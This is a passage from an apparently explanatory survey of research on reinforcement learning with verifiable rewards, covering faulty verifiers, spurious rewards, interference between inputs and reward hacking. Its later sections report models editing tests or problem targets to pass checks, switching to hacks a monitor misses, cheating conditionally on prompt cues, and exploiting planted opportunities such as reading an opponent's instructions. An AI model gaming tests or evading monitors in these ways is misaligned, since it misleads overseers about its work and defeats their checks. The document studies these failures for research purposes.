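| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

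Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread, and accuracy reached a plateau. When the conditional advantage was negative, the outcome depended on how common the phrase was at the start. "Let me verify" was rare enough for the policy to drop it and learn almost normally, but "reason step by" came to dominate the outputs, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. The two phrases had nearly the same conditional advantage, and their starting frequencies differed by only about seven percentage points.

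Reducing the verifier's errors can make the trained model less accurate. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted approximate answers and halved its range, so that it accepted only answers above the true value or only those below it. This verifier made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo3. They suggest that it trained the models to overestimate or underestimate. If the true answer is 100 and the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, a model unsure of its arithmetic does best by aiming at 100. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, the model is safer aiming at 105.

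This is why an average error rate can't predict the outcome. It is measured on the policy's current responses, and training changes how often the policy triggers each error. Accepting a random half of all wrong answers lowered accuracy by a few points, but accuracy collapsed with the "python" error, even though that verifier accepted very few wrong answers at first.

The same error can be harmless for another model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the verifier were correct.

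Using a correct verifier on some steps helped. In runs that would otherwise have plateaued, using it once every ten steps was mostly enough to restore learning. In the "python" run, accuracy still collapsed at that rate, and only more frequent use, such as every second step, prevented it. The models usually kept the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning. Because the faulty verifier then accepted everything, it had no further influence, and the steps with the correct verifier determined what the models learned.

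The results held across three random seeds and on a 32-billion-parameter model. But the task is simple, and the researchers planted each error by hand and applied it to every question. As they point out, real verifiers can have several interacting faults that also depend on the input. (A policy can then learn to exploit a fault only on the prompts where it works.)

### Which errors are harmless

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) identifies two kinds of reward error that usually do little harm. The first is a wrong reward that is still below the policy's initial average, because an answer with such a reward generally won't gain probability. The exception is when the answer is actually one of the best. The second is an error on an answer that the policy almost never gives, because that answer has little influence on the updates.

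The proof of the second result covers only initial probabilities below a limit that falls exponentially with the length of training. The phrase "add the first" appeared in only 5.1% of responses, but rewarding it still left accuracy more than 20 points below the level reached without errors.

Some reward errors help the policy learn. In one simulation, the best answer earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. The mediocre answer was more common at first, so the policy moved towards it and took a long time to move away, because plain softmax steps are slow to raise the probability of an answer that has become rare. When the researchers introduced an error by giving the mediocre answer −1, the policy went straight to the best one. The theory assumes a single input and exact gradients, so it doesn't cover effects between inputs.

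Shang and colleagues found a similar effect in a language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both. In some other cases, however, partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

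They also used the theory to improve the usual test of reward models, which counts how often a model ranks a worse answer above a better one. Their version ignores errors that are probably harmless. It was usually better at predicting which reward model would give the best training results, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues define reward hacking formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Take a true reward, a recorded reward and a set of possible policies. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if the set contains two policies A and B such that

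recorded reward of B > recorded reward of A, and true reward of B < true reward of A

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that if the set of policies includes every stochastic policy, almost every pair of rewards is hackable. The only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies the same way and pairs in which one reward is the same for every policy.

Whether two policies meet the definition of hacking depends on which inputs it covers. In the example with changed facts, recorded reward and true accuracy both rose on average, so the policies before and after training do not count as hacking overall. They do count when only changed facts are included, because the recorded score rose from 40% to 43% on those inputs while true accuracy fell from 50% to 35%.

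Whether a reward is hackable also doesn't determine what training will do. The "Certainly" and "python" verifiers are both hackable, since a policy that always includes the keyword and always answers wrongly gets a perfect recorded score, but only training with the "python" verifier led to such a policy. Shang and colleagues make a related argument that a reward error can be harmless even if it changes how policies are ranked, and can slow learning even if it doesn't.

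### Models that improved under random and incorrect rewards

Surprisingly, a useless verifier can seem to improve a policy, even though a mostly correct one can ruin it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH500, with several rewards that had little to do with correctness.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
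|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching an answer labelled incorrect | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

With Llama and OLMo models, the coin toss and the incorrect labels almost never helped and sometimes lowered accuracy.

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the difference to what the models did before training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run the code. It was right in 60.9% of answers with code and 28.0% of those without. (A table in the paper gives the second figure as 35.0%, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) After training with any of the spurious rewards, it used code in about 90% or more of its answers. When the researchers rewarded answers only for containing the word "python", code use passed 99% within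 20 steps and accuracy rose. Rewarding the same word ruined the models that Egashira and colleagues trained on arithmetic, where code was associated with wrong answers.

The use of code can't fully explain the gain. The gain disappeared when the researchers rewarded boxed answers only if they contained no Python. But when they combined the incorrect labels with the same no-Python condition, the gain on MATH500 was as large as before, although it was smaller on harder competitions.

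It is also unclear why rewarding responses by coin toss would favour code, since every response has an expected advantage of zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a probability, and give this explanation more weight in their 2026 revision. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. This could strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and results varied widely between random seeds.

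Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the direct effect of clipping is too small to be a useful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the policy's answers less varied, but not necessarily more accurate. They also find gains with Llama and QwQ models, so the gains are not limited to Qwen-Math.

A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to this contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the network layers that retrieve the memorised answers. The second study counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes what the study sets out to show. Shao and colleagues' results are better evidence of contamination. On AIME 2024, the coin toss and the incorrect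 labels each added 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, every reward except the one for correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But Chen and colleagues argue that their gains on other models show contamination does not fully explain the effect.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 20 of the supposedly incorrect labels and found that eight were right, usually because the problem had several valid answers or the checker didn't recognise a different format. They removed 16.4% of the data and retrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. On MATH500, the model scored 9 points below one trained on correct labels, compared with the 5-point gap that Shao and colleagues had found.

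This is a shortfall, but the comparison with the untrained model is less clear. Zhu and Kang found that training on wrong labels helped slightly when the model had one attempt at each question, but hurt by up to 6.1 points when it had several. Shao and colleagues found a much larger gain, which may partly reflect how they tested the starting model. Its accuracy depends heavily on the prompt, and they found that even meaningless placeholder text could raise that accuracy.

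When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as the answer key, accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. A random answer key almost always marks the correct answer wrong, and it rewards a particular wrong answer if the model happens to give it. A coin toss, by contrast, gives every response the same chance of a reward.

That difference also helps reconcile these results with Rad and colleagues' finding that random errors mainly slow learning. They flipped the verdict on each response separately, so J was the same on every question. A wrong label always marks the correct answer as wrong and a particular wrong answer as correct, so J is negative on that question whenever the policy sometimes gives that wrong answer. A dataset with half its labels wrong therefore mixes questions where J is 1 with questions where it is negative, even if the average is well above zero. In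 Zhu and Kang's tests with such a mixture, five algorithms meant to make training more robust all ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with clean labels.

Label errors of this kind are common. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the corrected examples raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points compared with training on the originals.

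## How can training on some inputs make a model worse on others?

Even without added rewards or checker errors, accuracy can fall in one context if the policy behaves the same way everywhere, as the search assistant did when it couldn't distinguish news questions from arithmetic questions.

### One habit in two contexts

Suppose 70% of a policy's training questions come from context A and 30% from context B. The policy can't yet tell the two contexts apart, so it takes a shortcut on half the questions in each, for example by testing the listed answers instead of solving the problem.

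| Context | Accuracy with shortcut | Accuracy without it | Before training | After training | If the policy could tell A from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 20% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Average | 62% | 46% | 54% | 62% | 74% |

Each extra percentage point of shortcut use raises accuracy on A by 0.4 points and lowers it on B by 0.4. Because A has more questions, average accuracy rises by 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.16 points. Questions from A push the policy toward the shortcut more than twice as often as questions from B push it away. By the end, the policy always takes the shortcut, and accuracy on B has fallen from 40% to 20%.

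GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't alter this balance, because rewards have the same standard deviation at 60% and 40% accuracy. But the two pushes would cancel if each context supplied the same number of questions, and accuracy would fall on A instead if B supplied most of them.

A policy can do well on A without getting worse on B. If it took the shortcut only on A, it would reach 80% on A and 60% on B. The prompt often shows which kind of question it is, so a language model may eventually learn to limit the shortcut to A. But the more often it takes the shortcut on B, the fewer answers it samples there without the shortcut, and the less it can learn from them.

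### How an update on one input reaches another

The general name for this effect is interference, a change in behaviour on one input caused by an update computed on another. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give a formula for it. If training makes a small update on response y to problem x, the log-probability of response y′ to another problem x′ changes by approximately

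learning rate × gradient similarity × advantage of y

The gradient similarity is the dot product of the gradients of log π(y|x) and log π(y′|x′), where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to problem x. It is positive if changing the weights to make one response more likely also makes the other more likely, and negative if it makes the other less likely.

In the shared-habit example, suppose a single weight controls how often the policy takes the shortcut. When the policy takes it 50% of the time, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for taking the shortcut and −0.5 for not taking it. Training then updates on a shortcut answer from A, with an advantage of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The similarity between that answer's gradient and the gradient for a non-shortcut answer on B is 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25, so the log-probability of the answer on B changes by 0.1 ×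 (−0.25) × 1 = −0.025. The chance of not taking the shortcut on B drops from 50% to about 48.75%, even though the update used no question from B.

If the policy used separate weights for the two contexts, the similarity would be zero and B would be unaffected. The similarity can also be positive, which is why training on one problem often helps with others. Computing it directly for a large model takes a lot of computation, so Nguyen and colleagues measured the changes in log-probability instead.

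### Ray interference

The idea is older than this kind of language-model training. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied a toy problem with two contexts, each of which rewards a different one of two actions. The policy has one weight for each context and a third that both contexts share. If J₁ and J₂ are the success rates in the two contexts, and u = J × (1 − J) for each, then

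rate of change of J₁ = 2u₁² − u₁u₂

The first term comes from context 1's own updates and the second from interference by context 2. At success rates of 10% in context 1 and 50% in context 2, u₁ is 0.09 and u₂ is 0.25. The success rate in context 1 changes at 0.0162 − 0.0225 = −0.0063, while the rate in context 2 changes at 0.125 − 0.0225 = +0.1025. The success rate falls in context 1 because the policy rarely succeeds there and so has few successes to learn from.

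Schaul and colleagues call this a winner-take-all region. In their toy problem, performance on context 1 eventually recovers. Once the policy has mastered context 2, the interference disappears and the policy can improve on context 1 through that context's own weight. But it starts from an even lower success rate, so the recovery can take a long time. With eight contexts, each plateau in the learning curve typically lasted exponentially longer than the one before. The shared-habit policy above has no separate weights, so the fall in its success rate is permanent.

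Training the same policy by showing it the right action in each context eliminated the plateaus. The shared weight still caused conflict, but the policy no longer had to find a correct action by itself before learning from it.

### Success in one attempt and in many

Most evidence of interference in language models comes from a measure other than ordinary accuracy. Accuracy is *pass@1*, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, then

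pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Benchmarks report the average over all problems. Researchers often use pass@256 to estimate how many problems a model can solve at all. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as in this invented test:

| Problems | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@256 before | pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier half | 50% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Harder half | 2% | 0.1% | 99.4% | 22.6% |
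| Average | 26% | 45% | 99.7% | 61.3% |

So pass@256 on a benchmark can fall even when overall accuracy doesn't. Sampling error aside, accuracy must have fallen on some of the problems, because pass@k on a single problem can't drop unless p does. But the drop in p may be small, here from 2% to 0.1%. Someone who asks each question once would hardly notice, while a system that samples hundreds of answers and checks them all would no longer solve most of the harder problems.

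### Which mathematics problems lost ground

Nguyen and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They used GRPO with eight answers per problem for 500 steps, and tested the models on four benchmarks. For the smaller Qwen model, average pass@1 rose steadily, but average pass@256 dropped below its starting value after about 300 steps and kept falling.

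The table gives results in per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model. "Many" means at least 250 attempts on MATH500 and Minerva, and more on AIME. SELF is the paper's proposed remedy.

| Benchmark | Before: one attempt | Before: many | GRPO: one attempt | GRPO: many | SELF: one attempt | SELF: many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.9 | 81.8 | 28.0 | 84.8 | 25.8 | 89.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.0 | 67.6 | 14.1 | 58.6 | 14.6 | 72.0 |
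| MATH500 | 59.7 | 96.0 | 80.4 | 92.8 | 79.8 | 97.8 |
| Minerva | 11.6 | 66.9 | 29.4 | 60.7 | 30.4 | 71.7 |

With GRPO, the chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts fell in ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, but single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) rose in all twelve.

The researchers ranked problems by how much the model's accuracy on them changed after training. They compared the 64 largest gains with the 64 largest losses on MATH500 and Minerva, and the three largest of each on each AIME exam. Before training, the model gave correct solutions a fairly high probability on the problems where accuracy later rose and a low probability on those where it fell, which fits the winner-take-all pattern. But the researchers chose the two sets after seeing the results, and with only 16 answers per problem, some of the losses are probably due to chance.

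They also compared pairs of checkpoints from the same run. The more the probability of earlier correct solutions had dropped between two checkpoints, the more pass@128 tended to drop. This supports interference as the cause, though a correct solution can also become less likely because the policy now prefers another correct one. The reward also depended on format, with a wrong answer scoring −0.5 if it was in a box and −1 otherwise, so the experiment doesn't completely rule out an effect from the format reward.

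The clearest case of a shared habit in the paper is a choice between writing code and reasoning in prose. Prose was more accurate on the training problems, and the Qwen models gradually gave up code almost entirely. On Minerva, however, code had been the more accurate method. Even so, pass@1 on Minerva rose from 11.6% to 29.4% for the larger model, so at most this was a shortfall. (Shao and colleagues found that code was the better method for the same model on MATH500, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite. The prompts may explain the difference.)

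SELF trains only on problems for which the model's greedy answer, built by choosing the most likely word at each step, is wrong. It also penalises the policy for giving less probability to the untrained model's solutions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, these changes raised success in many attempts above the starting level on all four benchmarks, and its pass@1 was at most about two points lower than with GRPO. The results don't separate the effects of the two changes.

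### Problems at the boundary

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, looks more closely at problems that a model rarely solves. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, means training on answers that a program can check.) Zhou defines *boundary prompts* as those that the untrained model solves in fewer than 10% of attempts but has more than a 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts, so its success rate p on them is between about 0.2% and 10%.

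Problems the model seldom solves rarely provide a training signal. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, a group of eight contains no correct answer 92% of the time, and GRPO then gets no signal from that group. Updates on other problems keep changing the shared weights, and they may make the correct answer too rare to sample before training has reinforced it enough.

Zhou's remedy, per-problem base anchoring, samples eight answers to each training problem from the untrained model. If at least one is correct, the problem gets ordinary GRPO training. If none is, the trainer omits the reward and only penalises the policy for drifting from the untrained model on that problem. This protects about 70% of the problems.

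Zhou tested the method with Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. The last column measures performance on 3,000 held-out problems, so any change there comes from training on other problems. The figures for GRPO and anchoring are averages of three runs, and the other two rows are from single runs.

| Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) | Change in pass@256 on boundary prompts (points) |
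|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 69.1 | – |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | −39 |
| GRPO, random 70% of problems protected | 22.4 | 69.7 | −24 |
| GRPO, low-success problems left out | 26.7 | 70.5 | −12 |
| Per-problem anchoring | 29.0 | 73.0 | +2 |

Protecting problems at random removed more than a third of the loss on boundary prompts, so part of the benefit comes from doing less reward training. Leaving out the low-success problems removed more than two thirds. This suggests that training on hard problems caused much of the loss on other hard problems, which the winner-take-all account would not predict.

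However, the size of the loss is doubtful. Zhou counts 654 boundary prompts that the GRPO model could no longer solve, but only 201 lost prompts of all kinds, and doesn't explain the mismatch. Losing 654 of 3,000 problems should have lowered overall pass@256 by about 20 points unless the model gained a similar number of problems elsewhere, but pass@256 barely changed.

SELF and per-problem anchoring treat hard problems in nearly opposite ways. SELF concentrates on problems the model tends to get wrong, while anchoring doesn't apply reward training to problems the model almost never gets right. They agree only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong but it sometimes finds a correct one. Both methods also keep the policy close to the untrained model, which may partly explain why both succeed.

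### Rare answers and group size

The number of answers in a group affects which correct answers survive. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group changes the policy without containing a particular rare kind of correct answer. If μ is the chance of any correct answer, τ the chance of the rare kind and N the group size, the probability is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

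The first term is the chance that the group contains no rare answer. The other two remove groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, since those give GRPO no learning signal. With μ at 50% and τ at 5%, the result is 45% for groups of two, 66% for groups of eight and 19% for groups of 32. It is lower for very small groups because they often give no learning signal, and for large groups because they usually include the rare answer.

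Experiments with Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern. These are averages in per cent over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 |

F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − share of correct answers)^γ. With γ = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.35 for a group with seven correct answers out of eight and 0.94 for a group with one. Problems that the policy already solves therefore have less influence on the shared parameters. This restored pass@256 to roughly the untrained model's level, except on three benchmarks from other fields. On those, pass@256 averaged 63.3%, compared with 70.7% before training and 55.9% with ordinary GRPO.

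Losing a rare correct answer doesn't lower pass@k on the same problem if a more common correct answer becomes more likely by the same amount. But it can hurt performance on other problems that need the rare method. Plyusov and colleagues also trained models on mazes in which only one route counted as correct, so there were no alternative answers to lose. Pass@k still dropped early in training, which means the policy had become less likely to find the correct route in some mazes.

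### Training that extends what a model can solve

A model can learn to solve some problems and lose the ability to solve others in the same training run. Yuan, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems while they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH dataset. Some problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early on, but more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

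They attribute the losses to training that continues after it stops being useful. One success in eight attempts suggests a success rate of about 12.5%, at which pass@256 is practically 100%. More training on that problem can barely improve its pass@256, but it still changes the shared weights. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the untrained model's on difficult benchmarks. This seems to conflict with Zhou's finding that leaving out low-success problems helped. The two experiments used different models, data and training rules, so they don't show which choice is better in general.

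*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, suggests that studies often disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new because their tasks differ in how well the original model already fits them. Training may add little on familiar tasks. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got right only after training, and found that the untrained model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. Verma gave a model 64 attempts at each of 30 problems before and after training. It solved 20 before and 19 after, and the trained model solved none of the ten that the untrained model had failed. Verma cancelled a longer training run as a result, but notes that the test didn't cover recipes designed for prolonged training.

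On unfamiliar tasks, the result of training can depend on whether the trainer gives the model some way to reach a first success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that when a model never samples a correct answer to a problem, it needs outside structure before it can learn from rewards. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs for a robot-sorting puzzle, in a notation they had invented. The untrained model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts, and GRPO made no progress when it rewarded only complete solutions. The researchers provided the missing structure by giving partial credit.

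Rewarding a program for each test case it passed got training started, but progress soon levelled off with almost no complete solutions. The researchers then switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. The per-test reward would have been a poor final goal, but it made the reward for complete solutions learnable.

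An ability that looks new may also be a new combination of old ones. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that, in an artificial grammar, training built procedures from simple steps that the original model could already perform but only weakly connected.

The evidence for tool-using agents is more tentative. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions that required searching, then compared which test questions it could solve within 64 attempts.

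| Test questions (100 of each) | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, not in training | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues emphasise the gain on dependent searches, but the net gain on independent searches was the same, with five gains and one loss in each category. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that favourable would occur by chance about 11% of the time in a single category. For the combined total of ten gains and two losses, the figure is about 2%. So training probably did extend what the agent could solve, but only slightly. The mathematics row shows no net loss in a skill that was left out of training.

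Sampling more answers per problem can also help a model that has stopped improving. *BroRL* (Hu, Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already had 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. It compared training with 16 and 512 answers per problem. With 512, the mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 63.0 and the code score from 52.0 to 54.2. With 16, the scores reached only 62.0 and 52.7, and pass@1 declined on some benchmarks as training went on.

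Their theory explains why larger groups are safer. An update can take probability away from correct answers that the group didn't contain, and this effect shrinks as the group grows. But the calculation covers only one problem at a time. Even with a group large enough to contain every correct answer to a question from A, the update would still favour the shortcut and carry it over to B.

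## Why can a behaviour persist on some inputs when training rewards its opposite?

In the shared-habit example, accuracy fell because the policy treated two contexts alike. A policy that can tell contexts apart may instead improve on most inputs but keep an old behaviour on a few where the right response almost never appears in training. This is an example of *conditional behaviour*, in which the policy acts differently when the input has a particular feature, such as a tag, a topic or an instruction.

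### Groups without a correct response

Suppose the search assistant guesses whenever an arithmetic question contains a currency symbol, and only 2% of its answers to those questions are correct. The chance that a group of eight contains no correct answer is

(1 − 0.02)^8 ≈ 0.85

In about 85% of groups, then, the primary reward is the same for every answer and gives no signal. Larger groups help, but not much if correct answers are very rare:

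| Chance that an answer is correct | Groups of 8 with none correct | Groups of 32 with none correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 3% |
| 2% | 85% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% |

In the other 15% of groups, the training update still favours correct answers. A single correct answer among eight gets an advantage of 2.65, so if correctness were the only reward, accuracy would probably rise from 2%, slowly at first. If accuracy started at 0.1%, the run might end before it began to improve.

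An auxiliary reward can prevent even the slow climb. Suppose the assistant searches on half of its attempts at these questions, and is never right after a search but right 4% of the time without one. About 84% of all groups then contain no correct answer but mix attempts with and without a search. In those groups, the usual bonus of 0.3 for searching alone determines the update. Searching earns 0.3 on average and not searching earns 0.04, so if training changes only how often the assistant searches, accuracy on these questions falls from 2% to zero.

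A gate would withhold the bonus from wrong answers, and DAPO's filter would discard the groups in which every answer is wrong. Either method would stop training from pushing the policy towards searching, but neither would give it a correct answer to learn from.

### Cheating in an arithmetic game

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies how models come to cheat in a game where every answer can be checked exactly. The model must combine a few given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It is given two Python files, one for its solution and one containing the test, and returns both. The recorded reward depends on whether the returned test passes, so the model can also earn it by editing the test or the problem. One model that had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10 changed the target to 175, which is 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

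Reinforcement learning alone led two of eight models to cheat, while the other six got better at the game. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by cheating. After this, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated on 80% to 90% of attempts at their peak, and their true success rate dropped. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, its cheating stayed near zero and its true success rate reached about 78%.

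So far, this is ordinary reward hacking, since the recorded reward favoured cheating. Khalifa and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for a hack. All three penalties brought hacking below 20%, and true success recovered.

But even the largest penalty leaves a hack with a reward of 0.25, while an honest failure earns 0. The effect therefore depends on what else is in the group:

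| Group of eight | Advantage of the hack |
|---|---|
| 4 correct, 1 hack, 3 honest failures | −0.59 |
| 0 correct, 1 hack, 7 honest failures | +2.65 |

The same penalty discourages cheating on problems the model often solves and encourages it on problems the model can't solve. A policy could therefore learn to cheat only when a problem looks hard. Khalifa and colleagues do not report the remaining hacks by difficulty, so it is unclear whether this happened. A penalty of a full point would remove the incentive, because a hack would then earn no more than a failed attempt.

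### Behaviour tied to an instruction

In another run, Khalifa and colleagues used a note in every training prompt to tell the model that it could rewrite the test so that it always passed. This technique, *inoculation prompting*, is supposed to tie an unwanted behaviour to an instruction that developers later remove. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated on nearly 100% of attempts with the note and hardly ever without it.

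The paper concludes that the cheating depended on the prompt and was not deeply internalised. That is good news if the note never appears again, but the policy still cheated on prompts that contained it. Further training on those prompts would do little to remove the behaviour, because nearly every attempt is a hack that passes the test and earns the same reward, and an honest solution would earn no more.

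The experiment compared the exact note with no note, so it doesn't show whether similar wording would bring the cheating back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide misbehaviour so that it appears only when the prompt contains certain cues. In one of its experiments, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on about 5,000 requests for bad security advice. In some versions of the requests, the user explained that they needed the advice as teaching material.

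Training on responses sampled from the model itself eliminated the conditional misbehaviour when the prompts included that explanation. Without it, this training left the model broadly misaligned, more so than training on responses from other sources did.

### Rewards that apply to only some prompts

An auxiliary reward can create conditional behaviour directly if it is available only on certain prompts. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, built six small environments of this kind and trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, in each. The auxiliary reward was available on about half of the prompts. The last column gives the rate of the unwanted behaviour before training.

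| Main task | Behaviour that earns extra reward | Prompts that pay it | Starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase | Repeating it more than once | Those that say "exactly one time" | 0.3% |
| Add two numbers | Using words such as "indeed" | Sums above 1,000 | 14.7% |
| Sort a list | Copying the list unsorted | Those that give no output format | 4.7% |
| Answer questions about objects | Using words such as "actually" | Questions about colour | 8.0% |
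| Answer questions about cities | Using words such as "indeed" | Cities in the Americas | 3.7% |
| Answer in a given role | Using flattering words | Open-ended questions | 3.0% |

Ordinary GRPO led to frequent hacking. The researchers had tuned the environments to make that happen, so we can't infer from this result how common hacking is in practice.

In most of these environments, the extra reward does not conflict with accuracy. "A banana is actually yellow" earns 1 point for the right colour and 0.1 for the extra word. The two do conflict in sorting, because a response can't both sort a list and copy it unsorted.

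For example, the list 9 2 5 1 8 becomes 1 2 5 8 9 when sorted. The main reward is the share of numbers in the right place. A copy of the original list has two of the five in place, so it earns 0.4. The extra reward for copying is 1 minus that share, or 0.6. If the two rewards are added, a perfect copy and a perfect sort both earn 1, and copying is much easier for a small model. On a prompt without the extra reward, copying earns 0.4 and sorting earns 1.

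Ward and colleagues tried a version in which it was hard to tell which prompts rewarded copying. The only visible difference was that prompts that didn't reward it had the largest number at the start of the list. The model copied the list on both kinds of prompt and never learned to sort, even though correct sorting received a higher reward on half of them. This is probably the clearest case in these experiments of a behaviour persisting on inputs where training rewards its opposite. Copying was highly rewarded on some prompts and carried over to the others through the shared weights, so the model produced no sorted lists for training to reinforce.

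The result was better when the prompts were easier to tell apart. In a variant of Countdown-Code with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, half of the prompts stated that only the arithmetic expression would count. The model could keep learning to solve problems honestly on those prompts, even if it always cheated on the others. All the training methods ended with roughly the same accuracy when cheating was impossible. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the clearer distinction between prompts may not explain the whole difference.

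### Corrections that miss some forms of a behaviour

A penalty can also fail because the monitor, the program that detects hacks, misses some of them. In the questions about objects, the monitor detected "actually", "exactly" and "quite" but not "indeed". Penalising the detected words taught the model to use "indeed" consistently.

Ward and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B on the original Countdown-Code game. Their monitor caught only hacks that replaced the test with one that always passed. After fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions but before reinforcement learning, the model hacked on 4.7% of attempts. When reinforcement learning penalised detected hacks, the model stopped replacing the test, but on about 26% of attempts it removed the rule about using each number once, which the monitor did not detect.

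Their alternative, GRAFT, adds two small sets of weights to the model. Responses flagged by the monitor update only one set, which the researchers delete after training. The monitor doesn't affect the reward, so switching to a hack that the monitor misses earns the policy no extra reward. Before the deletion, the model replaced the test on up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, its hack rate across all kinds of hack was 1.6%, and it solved more problems honestly than before reinforcement learning.

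GRAFT still needs examples of the desired behaviour, so it did not help in the sorting task with the hidden distinction, where the policy produced only copies. Penalties for detected copies did slightly better there because they made sorting worth learning on more prompts.

### How much hacking depends on the situation

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* that conditional behaviour is also common in finished models. They gave twelve models text-based games and a set of files, and planted opportunities to cheat. For example, a file might contain the solution, or the game's code might have a bug that allowed illegal moves. In two-player games, the model could read its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw.

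Each model had five runs per game, with three rounds per run. The table gives the percentage of runs with at least one hack for five of the twelve models, and the average for all twelve.

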